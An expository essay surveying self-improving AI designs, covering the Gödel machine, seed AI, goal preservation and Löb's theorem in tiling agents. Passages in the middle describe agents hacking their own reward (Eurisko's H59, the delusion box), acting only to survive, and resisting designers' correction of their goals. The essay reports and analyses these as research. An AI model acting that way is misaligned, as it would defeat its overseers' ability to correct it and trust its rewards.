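A program that accepts every immediate improvement can get stuck, because a small gain now may prevent a larger one later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rules this out for the Gödel machine. If the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction, starting an accepted rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another.

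The utility of waiting already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later, taking into account its probability and the delay before it comes. If the sorting machine would find a far better rewrite in a minute, but the current candidate would delete the searcher, waiting would be better. The target theorem would then be false, so the searcher could not prove it.

The utility of switching includes the effects of every rewrite that the new software would later make. A single proof therefore covers a change's effects on all later changes, including changes to the way the machine changes itself. Good's definition had led to an endless series of types of learning, but in the Gödel machine, as Schmidhuber put it, all the meta-levels collapse into one. The success-story algorithm also credits a change with everything that follows it, but it measures the results afterward and can undo mistakes,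 whereas the Gödel machine must prove that a change is worthwhile before making it.

"Globally optimal" here takes into account only the rewrites the machine could find in its remaining time. If the sorting machine has 100 hours left, a rewrite that would take 200 hours to find doesn't affect the comparison, however good it is.

The guarantee that a rewrite is good in expectation also depends on the axioms describing the hardware and the environment correctly. Schmidhuber's theorem requires the axioms to be consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose one axiom is that every list contains only whole numbers, and the new routine is faster because it relies on this. If lists with fractions arrive, the machine will sort them wrongly, even though its proof was valid.

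### What the machine could do to itself

Schmidhuber saw few limits on the kinds of rewrite the machine could make. It might change how the solver and searcher share the processor, or add theorems it has proved to its axioms so that later proofs are shorter. If it had 100 years to run, it might find that spending ten of them building faster hardware would be worthwhile. It might also delete its searcher, if the best strategy is to repeat one simple action forever. The sorting machine could delete its searcher too, since its old routine can keep up with the lists when it has the whole processor.

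The protected core includes only the hardware and a few reserved parts of the memory, such as the clock and the inputs. Everything else, including all the software, is protected by the acceptance rule. For instance, the machine can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current one. A utility function that assigned huge rewards to everything would fail this test. The same test would have blocked Eurisko's H59, which raised its own score without discovering anything.

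This doesn't protect the source of the rewards. If they reach the machine through a wire, and the axioms imply that the machine itself can send signals along that wire, it may be able to prove that doing so increases u. The proof would be correct, and the mistake would be the designer's choice of utility function. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) warned programmers that a badly chosen utility function would lead the machine toward a poor program.

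### Would it ever find a proof?

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore be unable to prove that some useful rewrites are useful, and Schmidhuber accepted that it would have to ignore them. He added that in such cases "humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, because people improve programs all the time by testing them, without proving anything, and Samuel's checkers program also improved without proofs.

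A better defense of the design is that test results can become part of a proof. The machine could try a new routine on a thousand lists, record the results with *state2theorem*, and use the rules of probability to derive an expected gain. But this requires an axiom that connects the test lists to future ones, such as the assumption that they are all random samples from the same source. A person has to supply that axiom, and it may be wrong.

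Some critics doubted that formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world. In a talk published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber replied that machine-learning researchers routinely prove theorems about expected rewards in random environments, and that a machine with suitable axioms could do the same. That is true, but researchers can choose assumptions that make their theorems provable, while the machine needs a theorem about its own code in its own environment over its remaining lifetime.

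Small rewrites may need only simple proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8:00 p.m., an agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to plan the best route, but it should be able to prove that it must leave now to avoid going hungry. It can work out the details later. For this example, Schmidhuber relaxed the target theorem to require only that the rewrite be at least as good as waiting.

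Even when a proof exists, the machine has to find it, and its initial search has the huge constants of Levin search. Michael Zhang, a PhD student in Toronto, commented that assuming a searcher that can compute the expected utility "almost feels like cheating", because the searcher is the hard part. This is a little unfair, since Schmidhuber did specify a searcher and it only has to compare utilities, but Zhang is right about the difficulty. Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems a designer should supply as axioms so that the searcher would not have to prove them.

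If the searcher never succeeds, the machine runs its original solver for its entire lifetime. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber called adding a searcher to an existing program "always harmless", reasoning that a computer twice as fast makes up for the lost time. However, the original program could use the faster computer too. If the sorting machine never finds a proof, it misses half of its lists without ever improving.

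### Attempts to build one

Three years after proposing the design, Schmidhuber wrote that practical implementations did "not yet exist". When he and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, set out to build one, they found the original description hard to turn into code. It adds up rewards over future time steps, but gives no convenient way to represent what the program will do at each step. The target theorem mentions the switchbit but not the rewrite that the bit controls. The description also left unclear how the machine should store its model of the environment, its lifespan and its rewards.

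Steunebrink and Schmidhuber solved these problems with *continuations*. A continuation is a representation of what a program is going to do next, such as "run A, then run either C or D, depending on the result of B". Utility becomes a function of a state s and a continuation c. In simplified notation:

u(s, c) = expected reward in s + expected value of u(s′, c′)

Here s′ and c′ are the state and continuation after the next instruction. The sum ends when no instructions remain. The new target theorem mentions the rewrite directly:

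u(s, "wait until time t, then run switchprog") > u(s, "carry on as usual")

The machine always calculates u with its current formula, even if s is a future state that contains a different one. Otherwise, it could justify any rewrite by changing the formula first. But it takes its model of the environment from s, because that model should change as the machine learns.

This version allows two kinds of search. The machine can derive theorems from the axioms until one matches the target, or it can start with a plausible rewrite, such as an optimization compilers already use, and run both alternatives on a copy of its state until it can show which is better or time runs out. The second approach seems much more promising, because most theorems have nothing to do with improving the program.

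Steunebrink also built Sleight, a system in which programs can inspect and change their own code while it runs. He described it in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On an ordinary desktop computer, a Sleight program had about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself. It could easily cripple itself but could not crash the simulated computer it ran on. Sleight was a "reflective bungalow", with one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states instead of 3-Lisp's endless tower of interpreters.

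Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but the Gödel machine was still "ongoing work". He was writing a formal description of how Sleight runs programs, for use by a program running in Sleight. He didn't yet know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover. Another possible obstacle was Löb's theorem, which limits how far a system can rely on its own proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that agents very similar to Gödel machines could still justify minor changes to themselves, under certain assumptions about the outside world.

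Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports a machine proving that a rewrite would be useful. The work is good evidence that a program can have the necessary access to itself, but it did not test the search for proofs. Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" that anyone could start a Gödel machine and just wait. He thought people might have to test and correct a growing AI system, much as they do with children.

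### The 2026 equivalence claim

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented a proof that their self-simulating program, constructed with Kleene's theorem, is equivalent to the Gödel machine. Their paper is about large language models, but the proof doesn't show that a model able to examine itself would have the Gödel machine's guarantee.

In its general form, the program can use almost any evaluator V to score its simulated runs and almost any modifier M to rewrite itself. Zhang and colleagues obtain the equivalence by replacing both. The new evaluator accepts a change only if the simulated run contains a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem. The new modifier is a proof searcher that tries proof techniques in the same order as Schmidhuber's.

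With the same initial code, the two systems then make the same rewrites in the same order, because they have the same acceptance rule and the same search. Zhang and colleagues call the two acceptance conditions "definitionally equal".

The result therefore depends mainly on these two replacements. It also requires complete access to the program's source code, an exact simulation of the hardware, consistent axioms and a formal utility function. Kleene's theorem provides only the source code access. If V is a test score instead of a proof check, optimality is not guaranteed.

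The definition of equivalence also ignores how long each system takes, which matters because the Gödel machine's utility function depends on time. Simulating a processor is usually slower than running a program on it directly, and a sorting machine that took ten times as long over every step would fall far behind in sorting its lists.

Zhang and colleagues conclude in one theorem that every rewrite by the modified program is globally optimal, but elsewhere they write that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality". These claims conflict unless the second applies only to programs that judge changes by short simulations. If it does, the guarantee of optimality comes from the proofs and not from introspection.

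They do not claim that current language models meet their conditions. In their view, these models have only "quasi-introspection", a partial and unreliable knowledge of their own workings. They also point out that practical self-improving systems have dropped the proof requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on tests instead.

To apply the theorem to a language model, developers would have to give the model a complete description of itself, a formal utility function, and axioms about its hardware and environment, and then block every change that it couldn't prove useful. This would make the model a Gödel machine, but it would not yet have proved any change useful.

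## Seed AI, a first program designed to redesign itself

Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a program he called a seed AI, which would redesign itself more as an engineer would, by understanding what each of its parts was for. A Gödel machine doesn't need this understanding, as long as it can prove that a change is worthwhile. When someone on a mailing list compared Yudkowsky's idea to the evolution of life, he disputed the comparison in *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He later wrote that evolution is design and testing with no intelligence at all, and he wanted a seed AI to use whatever intelligence it had.

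Yudkowsky set out the proposal in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and developed it in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). A seed AI would start well below human level, but it would need all the main parts of a mind from the beginning, working together, however badly. Yudkowsky did not expect an unintelligent program to become intelligent by improving itself. He wrote that recursive self-improvement is "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to ..."

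### A mind in five layers

The lowest of the design's five layers is ordinary program code. Above it are sensory modalities, each of which handles one kind of input, as the visual system does. The next three layers are concepts, which come from experience, thoughts, which combine concepts, and deliberation, which is made up of sequences of thoughts. The AI uses deliberation to explain, predict, plan and design, and could also use it to redesign its own lower layers. People can't do this, because they can't inspect or adjust individual neurons by thinking about them.

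Yudkowsky also wanted to give the AI a sensory modality for code. He compared human programmers to blind painters, who must work out by abstract reasoning what a sighted painter sees. An AI that perceived the structure of programs directly might become a better programmer than people while it was still worse than them at most other things.

Self-understanding would begin with simple observations. The AI would notice when it used a heuristic, learn to predict the results, and then give more computing time to the heuristics that worked. To redesign itself, it would need to understand much more. Yudkowsky described four stages:

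| Stage | What the AI can do with its own code |
|---|---|
| 1 | Make code faster without changing the algorithm, like an optimizing compiler |
| 2 | Replace one algorithm with another that serves the same purpose |
| 3 | Invent algorithms and test them with simple measures of usefulness |
| 4 | Trace how each piece of code contributes to intelligence, and add new mental processes |

The AI can reach a stage without having good ideas. At stage 3 it can invent new algorithms, but they may all be worse than the ones its programmers wrote. Early on, it would improve only small parts of itself, using performance measures that the programmers supplied, and nearly all progress would come from the programmers.

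Yudkowsky acknowledged that the paper describes a mind without explaining how to build one. It is therefore much less specific than Schmidhuber's design, which at least defines exactly what test a rewrite must pass. Nobody has built a seed AI from the paper.

### Why Eurisko stalled

Yudkowsky admired Eurisko's editable heuristics and was surprised that later projects hardly reused them. He guessed that this was because the source code wasn't public and the design was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon.

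In a 2008 dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that Eurisko stalled because its improvements to itself did not lead to enough further improvements. They came from trial and error or fairly simple rules, which couldn't search for better designs the way an AI researcher would. Eurisko's history mostly supports this. The biggest new source of useful heuristics was Lenat's decision to break the old ones into small slots, which took him six years.

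Lenat thought the problem was instead that Eurisko needed many new concepts and heuristics for every subject, which he had to enter by hand. Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg recount that this led him to start Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge. The two explanations are compatible. Eurisko's lack of knowledge meant each new subject took a lot of work, but more facts about the world would not have stopped it from breaking its own control code.

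### Goals that survive a rewrite

A program that can rewrite all of itself can also rewrite its goals, and every later version would then work toward the changed goals. Yudkowsky wrote a separate book-length document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), about designing a benevolent goal system.

In the 2002 design, a subgoal is desirable only to the extent that the AI predicts it will serve the final goal. For example, "use less memory" is a good subgoal only when memory is short. Eurisko, by contrast, stored each heuristic's worth as a separate number, so the heuristic H59 could raise its own number without being useful.

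Yudkowsky argues on his website that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want that now. Likewise, an AI that can predict the effects of changing itself should tend to keep its final goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, calling goal preservation a basic drive of any sufficiently intelligent system.

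Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose it has 100 games left and would win 60 of them, but only 5 if it stopped caring about the result. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of doing so:

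| Type of agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: uses the utility function it will have later | 60 | 100 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant: uses its present utility function, but assumes its play won't change | 60 | 60 | Could do either |
| Realistic: uses its present utility function and predicts its new play | 60 | 5 | Leaves itself alone |

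Only the realistic agent behaves as Yudkowsky and Omohundro expected. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already shown that such an agent has at least one optimal strategy in which it never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues proved the stronger result that under any optimal strategy, the changes the agent actually makes are harmless when judged by its original goals.

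### Where goal preservation fails

The proof assumes that the agent always takes the best available action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that if it doesn't, its alignment with the original goal can deteriorate exponentially. For example, if each version accepts a successor that is 1% worse by the original goal, only 37% of the value remains after 100 rewrites. Inaccurate knowledge doesn't have this effect, because an agent with false beliefs may act badly but still has no reason to change its goal.

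An agent can also keep its goal and give up its intelligence. Orseau and Ring (2011) described one such case, the Simpleton Gambit, in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*. The environment offers the agent a high reward for turning itself into a program that always does the same thing. An agent whose goal is to maximize reward should accept if the reward is high enough.

In a companion paper, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents a "delusion box" that can replace their inputs with anything they like. Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it would get without using the box if the box does exist. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth more than p, and not using it is worth less than pr + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box,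 at the latest, once

p > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, this happens when the agent is 67% sure that the box exists. The agent's goal is still to maximize the reward signal. Ring and Orseau noted that the Gödel machine's proof requirement wouldn't prevent this either.

They then let the environment alter the agent's code. A reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box can give itself full reward as long as its code stays intact, so in the simple case they analyzed, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Agents that try to reach a goal or predict their inputs also tend to use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't, because it learns nothing from inputs it made up. However, this helps only designers who want an agent that seeks knowledge above all else.

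*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) suggested a more general remedy, in which the agent uses its inputs to build a model of the world and then calculates utility from that model. A chess agent built this way would value winning, so it would gain nothing from a fake message saying it had won. The remedy depends on the model correctly identifying what the designer cares about, which is much easier for chess than for human welfare.

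Preserving goals successfully can also cause problems. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn its goals gradually from people, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because it judges the change only by its present goals.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard tried to prevent this kind of conflict between an agent's current utility function and the definition it is supposed to follow. His *self-modeling* agents learn models of both their environment and their own decision-making. This also lets them estimate the value of having more computing power, which AIXI can't do. But the agents still need a good definition of human values, which Hibbard proposed to learn statistically from people.

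### Three kinds of growth

Even a seed AI with perfectly stable goals might improve slowly. A simple model treats its ability as a single number, I, that grows at a rate of

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ

Here c is a constant, and k measures how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. The relative growth rate is c × Iᵏ⁻¹. It falls as I rises if k is below 1, stays the same if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Starting from an ability of 1 and growth of 10% per year, the model gives:

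| Years | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | No value |

With k = 2, ability becomes infinite after exactly ten years. No real machine could do this, so the model must break down before then, for instance when the machine runs out of hardware or energy. With k = 1.1 and the same starting point, ability becomes infinite only after 100 years, so a k above 1 doesn't necessarily mean an imminent explosion.

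The value of k also depends on the scale used to measure ability. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same machine has k = 1 on the first scale and k = 0 on the second. A prediction that I becomes infinite in finite time is more robust, because the logarithm of I becomes infinite at the same moment.

The discrete version treats improvements as separate steps. If the first adds g and each later one adds r times as much as the one before, the total gain for r below 1 is

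g + gr + gr² + … = g/(1 − r)

The total is twice the first gain if r is 0.5 and 100 times the first gain if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that the key question is whether an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, which corresponds to r = 1.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares r to the number of new neutrons each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, this number was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because some neutrons were released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth therefore depends on both the size of each gain and how soon it leads to the next. An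 AI that has to wait for a new chip factory will improve far more slowly than one that can rewrite its software or rent more computers.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, used a related formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

In this formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence, I, grows is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first, but eventually the AI may supply most of it. If effort is then proportional to I and recalcitrance stays constant, I grows exponentially. If the growth rate is written as proportional to I^k, k is ½ when recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, and 2 when it falls in proportion to 1/I. The formula helps organize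 the disagreement about how fast such a system would improve, but it can't settle it because nobody has an independent measure of recalcitrance.

### One machine or a whole economy?

Yudkowsky thought that an AI could probably grow explosively. Human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially even though people couldn't use it to redesign their brains, which have stayed almost the same. An AI could redesign itself, so he expected it to grow faster. He also argued that evolution had not needed exponentially more time for each substantial gain in our ancestors' intelligence, though he called his brief version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence suggests that evolution had not run out of improvements by the time it produced humans, but a machine redesigning its own software might run out much sooner.

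One argument that self-improvement would bring diminishing returns is that many search problems require exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI that invests work w in improving itself gains only log w. If w is 1,000, the gain is 3 (using base 10). Reinvesting it gives log 1,003, or about 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* says that returns do diminish at each level, from hardware to learning methods, but that gains at about 30 sublevels could multiply. If each sublevel improved performance by 10%, the total gain would be very large but finite, a factor of about 17.

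Hanson's main objection was that one AI was unlikely to pull far ahead of everyone else. In the debate, he imagined a company called UberTool that claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another. It asks investors to fund years of secret work and promises to then take over many industries at once. Hanson thought investors should be very skeptical, because firms usually do better by buying most of their tools and selling their own. Innovations then spread, and the whole economy improves together.

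He still expected fast growth. In 1998 he had predicted that machine intelligence would cut the world economy's doubling time to between a month and a year. His dispute with Yudkowsky was largely about whether the gains would stay inside one project. If a project contributes 1% of the world's progress in AI, it has to become 99 times as productive to match everyone else combined, and its rivals will meanwhile be buying or copying its best ideas.

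This argument is strong as long as a project depends on other people's chips, data and research. It weakens if AI systems do most of the research themselves, because their owner can then add researchers by copying software and keep the results private. Even then, a lead would last only if the project gained more from its private research than it lost by not trading. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had measurements to show which would be larger.

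### What Yudkowsky said later

In 2002 Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI as soon as his institute had the money, and believed that civilization would benefit greatly from intelligence beyond the human level. He has since abandoned this work. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete, including *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, even though it came out in a book in 2007.

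Yudkowsky turned instead to a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself "deterministically and precisely", including the part that makes the modifications, and so had to deal with Löb's theorem. By 2025 he no longer wanted anyone to build such a mind soon, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares called for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

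## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An AI that redesigns itself will usually build successors that can redesign themselves too. If it accepts a change only after proving it is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule, it has to judge whether the successor's proofs will be right. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this hard, even when the successor is an exact copy.

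### What a theory can't prove about itself

Let T be a formal theory, which is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them. Numbers can encode statements and proofs, so if T includes basic arithmetic, it can express claims about what T proves. Write □φ for "T proves φ" and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is then:

*If T is consistent, T does not prove ¬□⊥.*

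In words, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem is more general:

*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

The formula □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who relies on T believes this about every φ, but T can prove it only for those φ that T also proves. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is ⊥. If T proved its own consistency, it would prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove ⊥.

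The proof needs three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- T proves that if □A, then □□A.

It also needs a sentence ψ that means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". A trick much like the one in a quine produces such a sentence for any φ. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ:

1. T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ.
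2. T therefore proves □ψ → □φ. If ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → φ, by step 1, and so is □ψ, by the third fact. Together these make φ provable, by the second fact.
3. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, so it also proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. By the first fact, T proves □ψ.
6. Steps 3 and 5 together give φ.

Löb's theorem can be useful for showing that programs will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* describes two copies of a program that read each other's source code, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Both do cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so T proves that if "both cooperate" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is then provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

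The same reasoning can also be a weakness. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) warns that a system will end up accepting any claim it can show would be correct if accepted. An attacker could design a harmful claim with this property.

### An agent that can't approve its own copy

Suppose a sorting machine must never lose a list. It takes an action a only if it finds a proof in T of the statement safe(a), which means that a loses no lists. One possible action is to replace itself with a faster machine that follows the same rule.

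1. By reading the successor's code, the machine can prove that the successor will take an action a only if □safe(a).
2. To approve the successor, the machine has to conclude that those actions really are safe, so it needs □safe(a) → safe(a).
3. It can't predict which actions the successor will take, so it needs this for every possible a.
4. One possible action is to erase all the lists. If T proves □safe(erase) → safe(erase), then by Löb's theorem T proves safe(erase).

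So unless T proves that erasing the lists is safe, the machine can't approve its successor by this argument. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They were trying to design *tiling agents*, which approve successors that share their goals and their standard for approving successors, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

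The machine could avoid step 3 by checking every action in advance, but a better decision-maker is of little use if its predecessor has to make all the decisions first. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, but, as *Vingean reflection* explains, they had good reason to believe that it was searching effectively for ways to win. This kind of abstract reasoning about an agent whose exact choices are unpredictable is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds smarter than one's own.

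Fallenstein and Soares showed how the obstacle arises for agents that maximize expected utility. Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a "suggester" that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester can propose another action only if it also supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. If T could prove that the conclusions of all such proofs are true, it would also prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback. The fallback would then be the worst possible policy, which is absurd if the other options include destroying the world.

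Limiting the length of the proofs doesn't remove the problem. For any fixed length, T can prove that its proofs up to that length are correct, but a more capable successor may find longer ones. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates a bounded version of Löb's theorem that the logician Andrew Critch proved in 2019. Roughly, suppose T proves that, for every large enough k, φ is true if T has a proof of it no longer than k. Then, for every large enough k, T has a proof of φ no longer than k.

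### Four theories, three rewrites

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent one theory from proving that a weaker theory is right. The simplest way round the obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed, uses a stack of theories. T₀ can be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that starts with T₃ can then approve three successors in a row:

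| Machine | Theory it uses | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | One that uses T₂ |
| First successor | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| Second successor | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | None that relies on proofs in T₀ |

These theories are consistent if ZFC plus an axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent, which mathematicians often assume. But each machine has a weaker theory than the one before it, and the last machine cannot prove that a successor would be trustworthy.

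Starting with a theory higher in the sequence only delays the point at which the machine runs out of theories. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, a machine that leaves its code alone is still choosing a successor, which is the same machine a moment later. A machine that made one such choice every second, and used up one theory each time, would get through a million theories in less than 12 days.

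### The procrastination paradox

An agent can go wrong by assuming that a successor with the same theory will be right. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that has to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have a proof that some later version will. The agent concludes that it can safely wait, since some version will press the button eventually. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

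This is the procrastination paradox. Surprisingly, the Löbian obstacle leads an agent to do the right thing here. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't prove that its successor will press the button, so it presses the button itself. A good solution has to let an agent trust its successors without letting it pass a job on forever. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the two ways to fail as "inconsistency or conservatism".

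Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes an idea of Fallenstein's called *parametric polymorphism*, which lets every successor use the same theory. The theory has a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. Roughly, the extra axiom is that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Suppose the sorting machine has to prove that its lists will be safe for the next κ steps. It checks the first step directly. After that, its successor will act only on a proof that the lists are safe for κ more steps, which the axiom turns into a guarantee of κ − 1 steps. Adding the first step gives κ steps. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor, and so on indefinitely. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the axiom is weaker than "everything I prove is true." Applied to a contradiction, the axiom implies only that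 the theory is consistent or κ is 0, and the theory can't prove that κ isn't 0.

This approach gives a weaker guarantee. People who accept the theory can conclude that the lists are safe for any number of steps, because the argument holds for every value of κ. But the machine can't use this argument to reach the same conclusion, and the argument works only for goals that stay useful when they lose a step each time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote that their methods only partly solved the underlying puzzles.

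Fallenstein and Soares considered another result more promising. There is an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, where each can prove that the next is right about statements of a certain kind. These statements say that something a computer can check holds at every step, such as "the machine never loses a list". An agent that only has to prove such statements can therefore approve successors forever. "Somebody eventually presses the button" isn't one of them, because no finite wait would show it to be false, so the agent can't use these theories to justify procrastinating.

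This restriction is less severe than it looks, because some utility comparisons also fit the required form under discounting, where later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 at the first step, ½ at the second, ¼ at the third, and so on. After ten steps, the remaining rewards total at most 1/512. Comparing two policies over an infinite future then becomes an infinite list of finite checks, each with a known margin for the rewards it leaves out. This method doesn't apply to an agent that has to finish a job eventually but doesn't care when, like the one with the button, because that agent doesn't discount.

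### What logical induction supplies

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. A system could perhaps be very confident in its own judgment without being certain. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others designed such a system the same year, but it turned out to have almost the same procrastination paradox.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. For example, it can give a distant digit of pi a 10% chance of being 7 until it has had time to calculate the digit. The program treats its probabilities as prices in a market where other programs buy and sell bets on the statements. It sets the prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a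 limited amount.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later self. In the long run, if it learns that its future self will give a statement a probability of 80%, its present probability for that statement also approaches 80%. This is much closer to how a sensible person treats better-informed advice than anything T can prove about itself.

But the guarantee applies only in the long run. As a comment on *Working through a small tiling result* notes, the total error is limited, but serious mistakes are still possible at any particular time. One of them could be approving a bad successor. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it assigns probabilities without choosing actions. Researchers still have to add a decision rule and show that it leads to good self-modifications.

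### Tiling results from 2025 and 2026

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, tried to prove tiling results for *updateless decision theory*. An agent that follows this theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. In the simplest version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy all at once. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, a policy that includes rewriting itself is no better than one that produces the same behavior without rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

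The researchers found this unsatisfying because an agent that chooses everything at once never has to trust a later decision, so they also studied an agent that makes one decision at a time. Such an agent can do badly by failing to cooperate with itself. For example, an agent might have to choose a green or red button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will probably be red, it will choose red too.

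Demski and colleagues assumed that no such traps exist, that each self-modification changes only one future choice, and that it can't force further self-modifications. They also assumed that the agent can estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admitted that it almost violates the Vingean principle they were trying to respect. Under these and some other assumptions, the agent again never strictly prefers to modify itself.

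This shows that an agent won't discard a good decision rule, which matters for keeping safeguards in place. It helps much less with self-improvement. The original problem was how an agent could approve a more capable successor, but this agent has no use for one because the assumptions already give it most of what a better reasoner could offer.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent misjudge the value of its future choices, and shows that an error of ε can make a self-modification look at most ε better than leaving the agent alone. Under further conditions, the average error tends to zero as the agent learns, but this doesn't rule out rare disasters. An agent that makes a serious mistake only at rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million makes just seven mistakes in a million rounds, but the first irreversible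 one could be enough to ruin it. Demski's *understanding trust project update* from January 2026 describes another paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considered the paper an incremental improvement.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) presents a much simpler result that still uses formal proof. A program is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. The goal is a good chain, in which the program and every successor after it accept the chocolate. An obvious design accepts any successor that it can prove will start only good chains, but by Löb's theorem this program can't accept itself as a successor.

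Payor changed the definition of "good" so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good. The program accepts only successors that it can prove are good, so it automatically meets the second condition and can accept itself. It also accepts every successor that the original design would have accepted.

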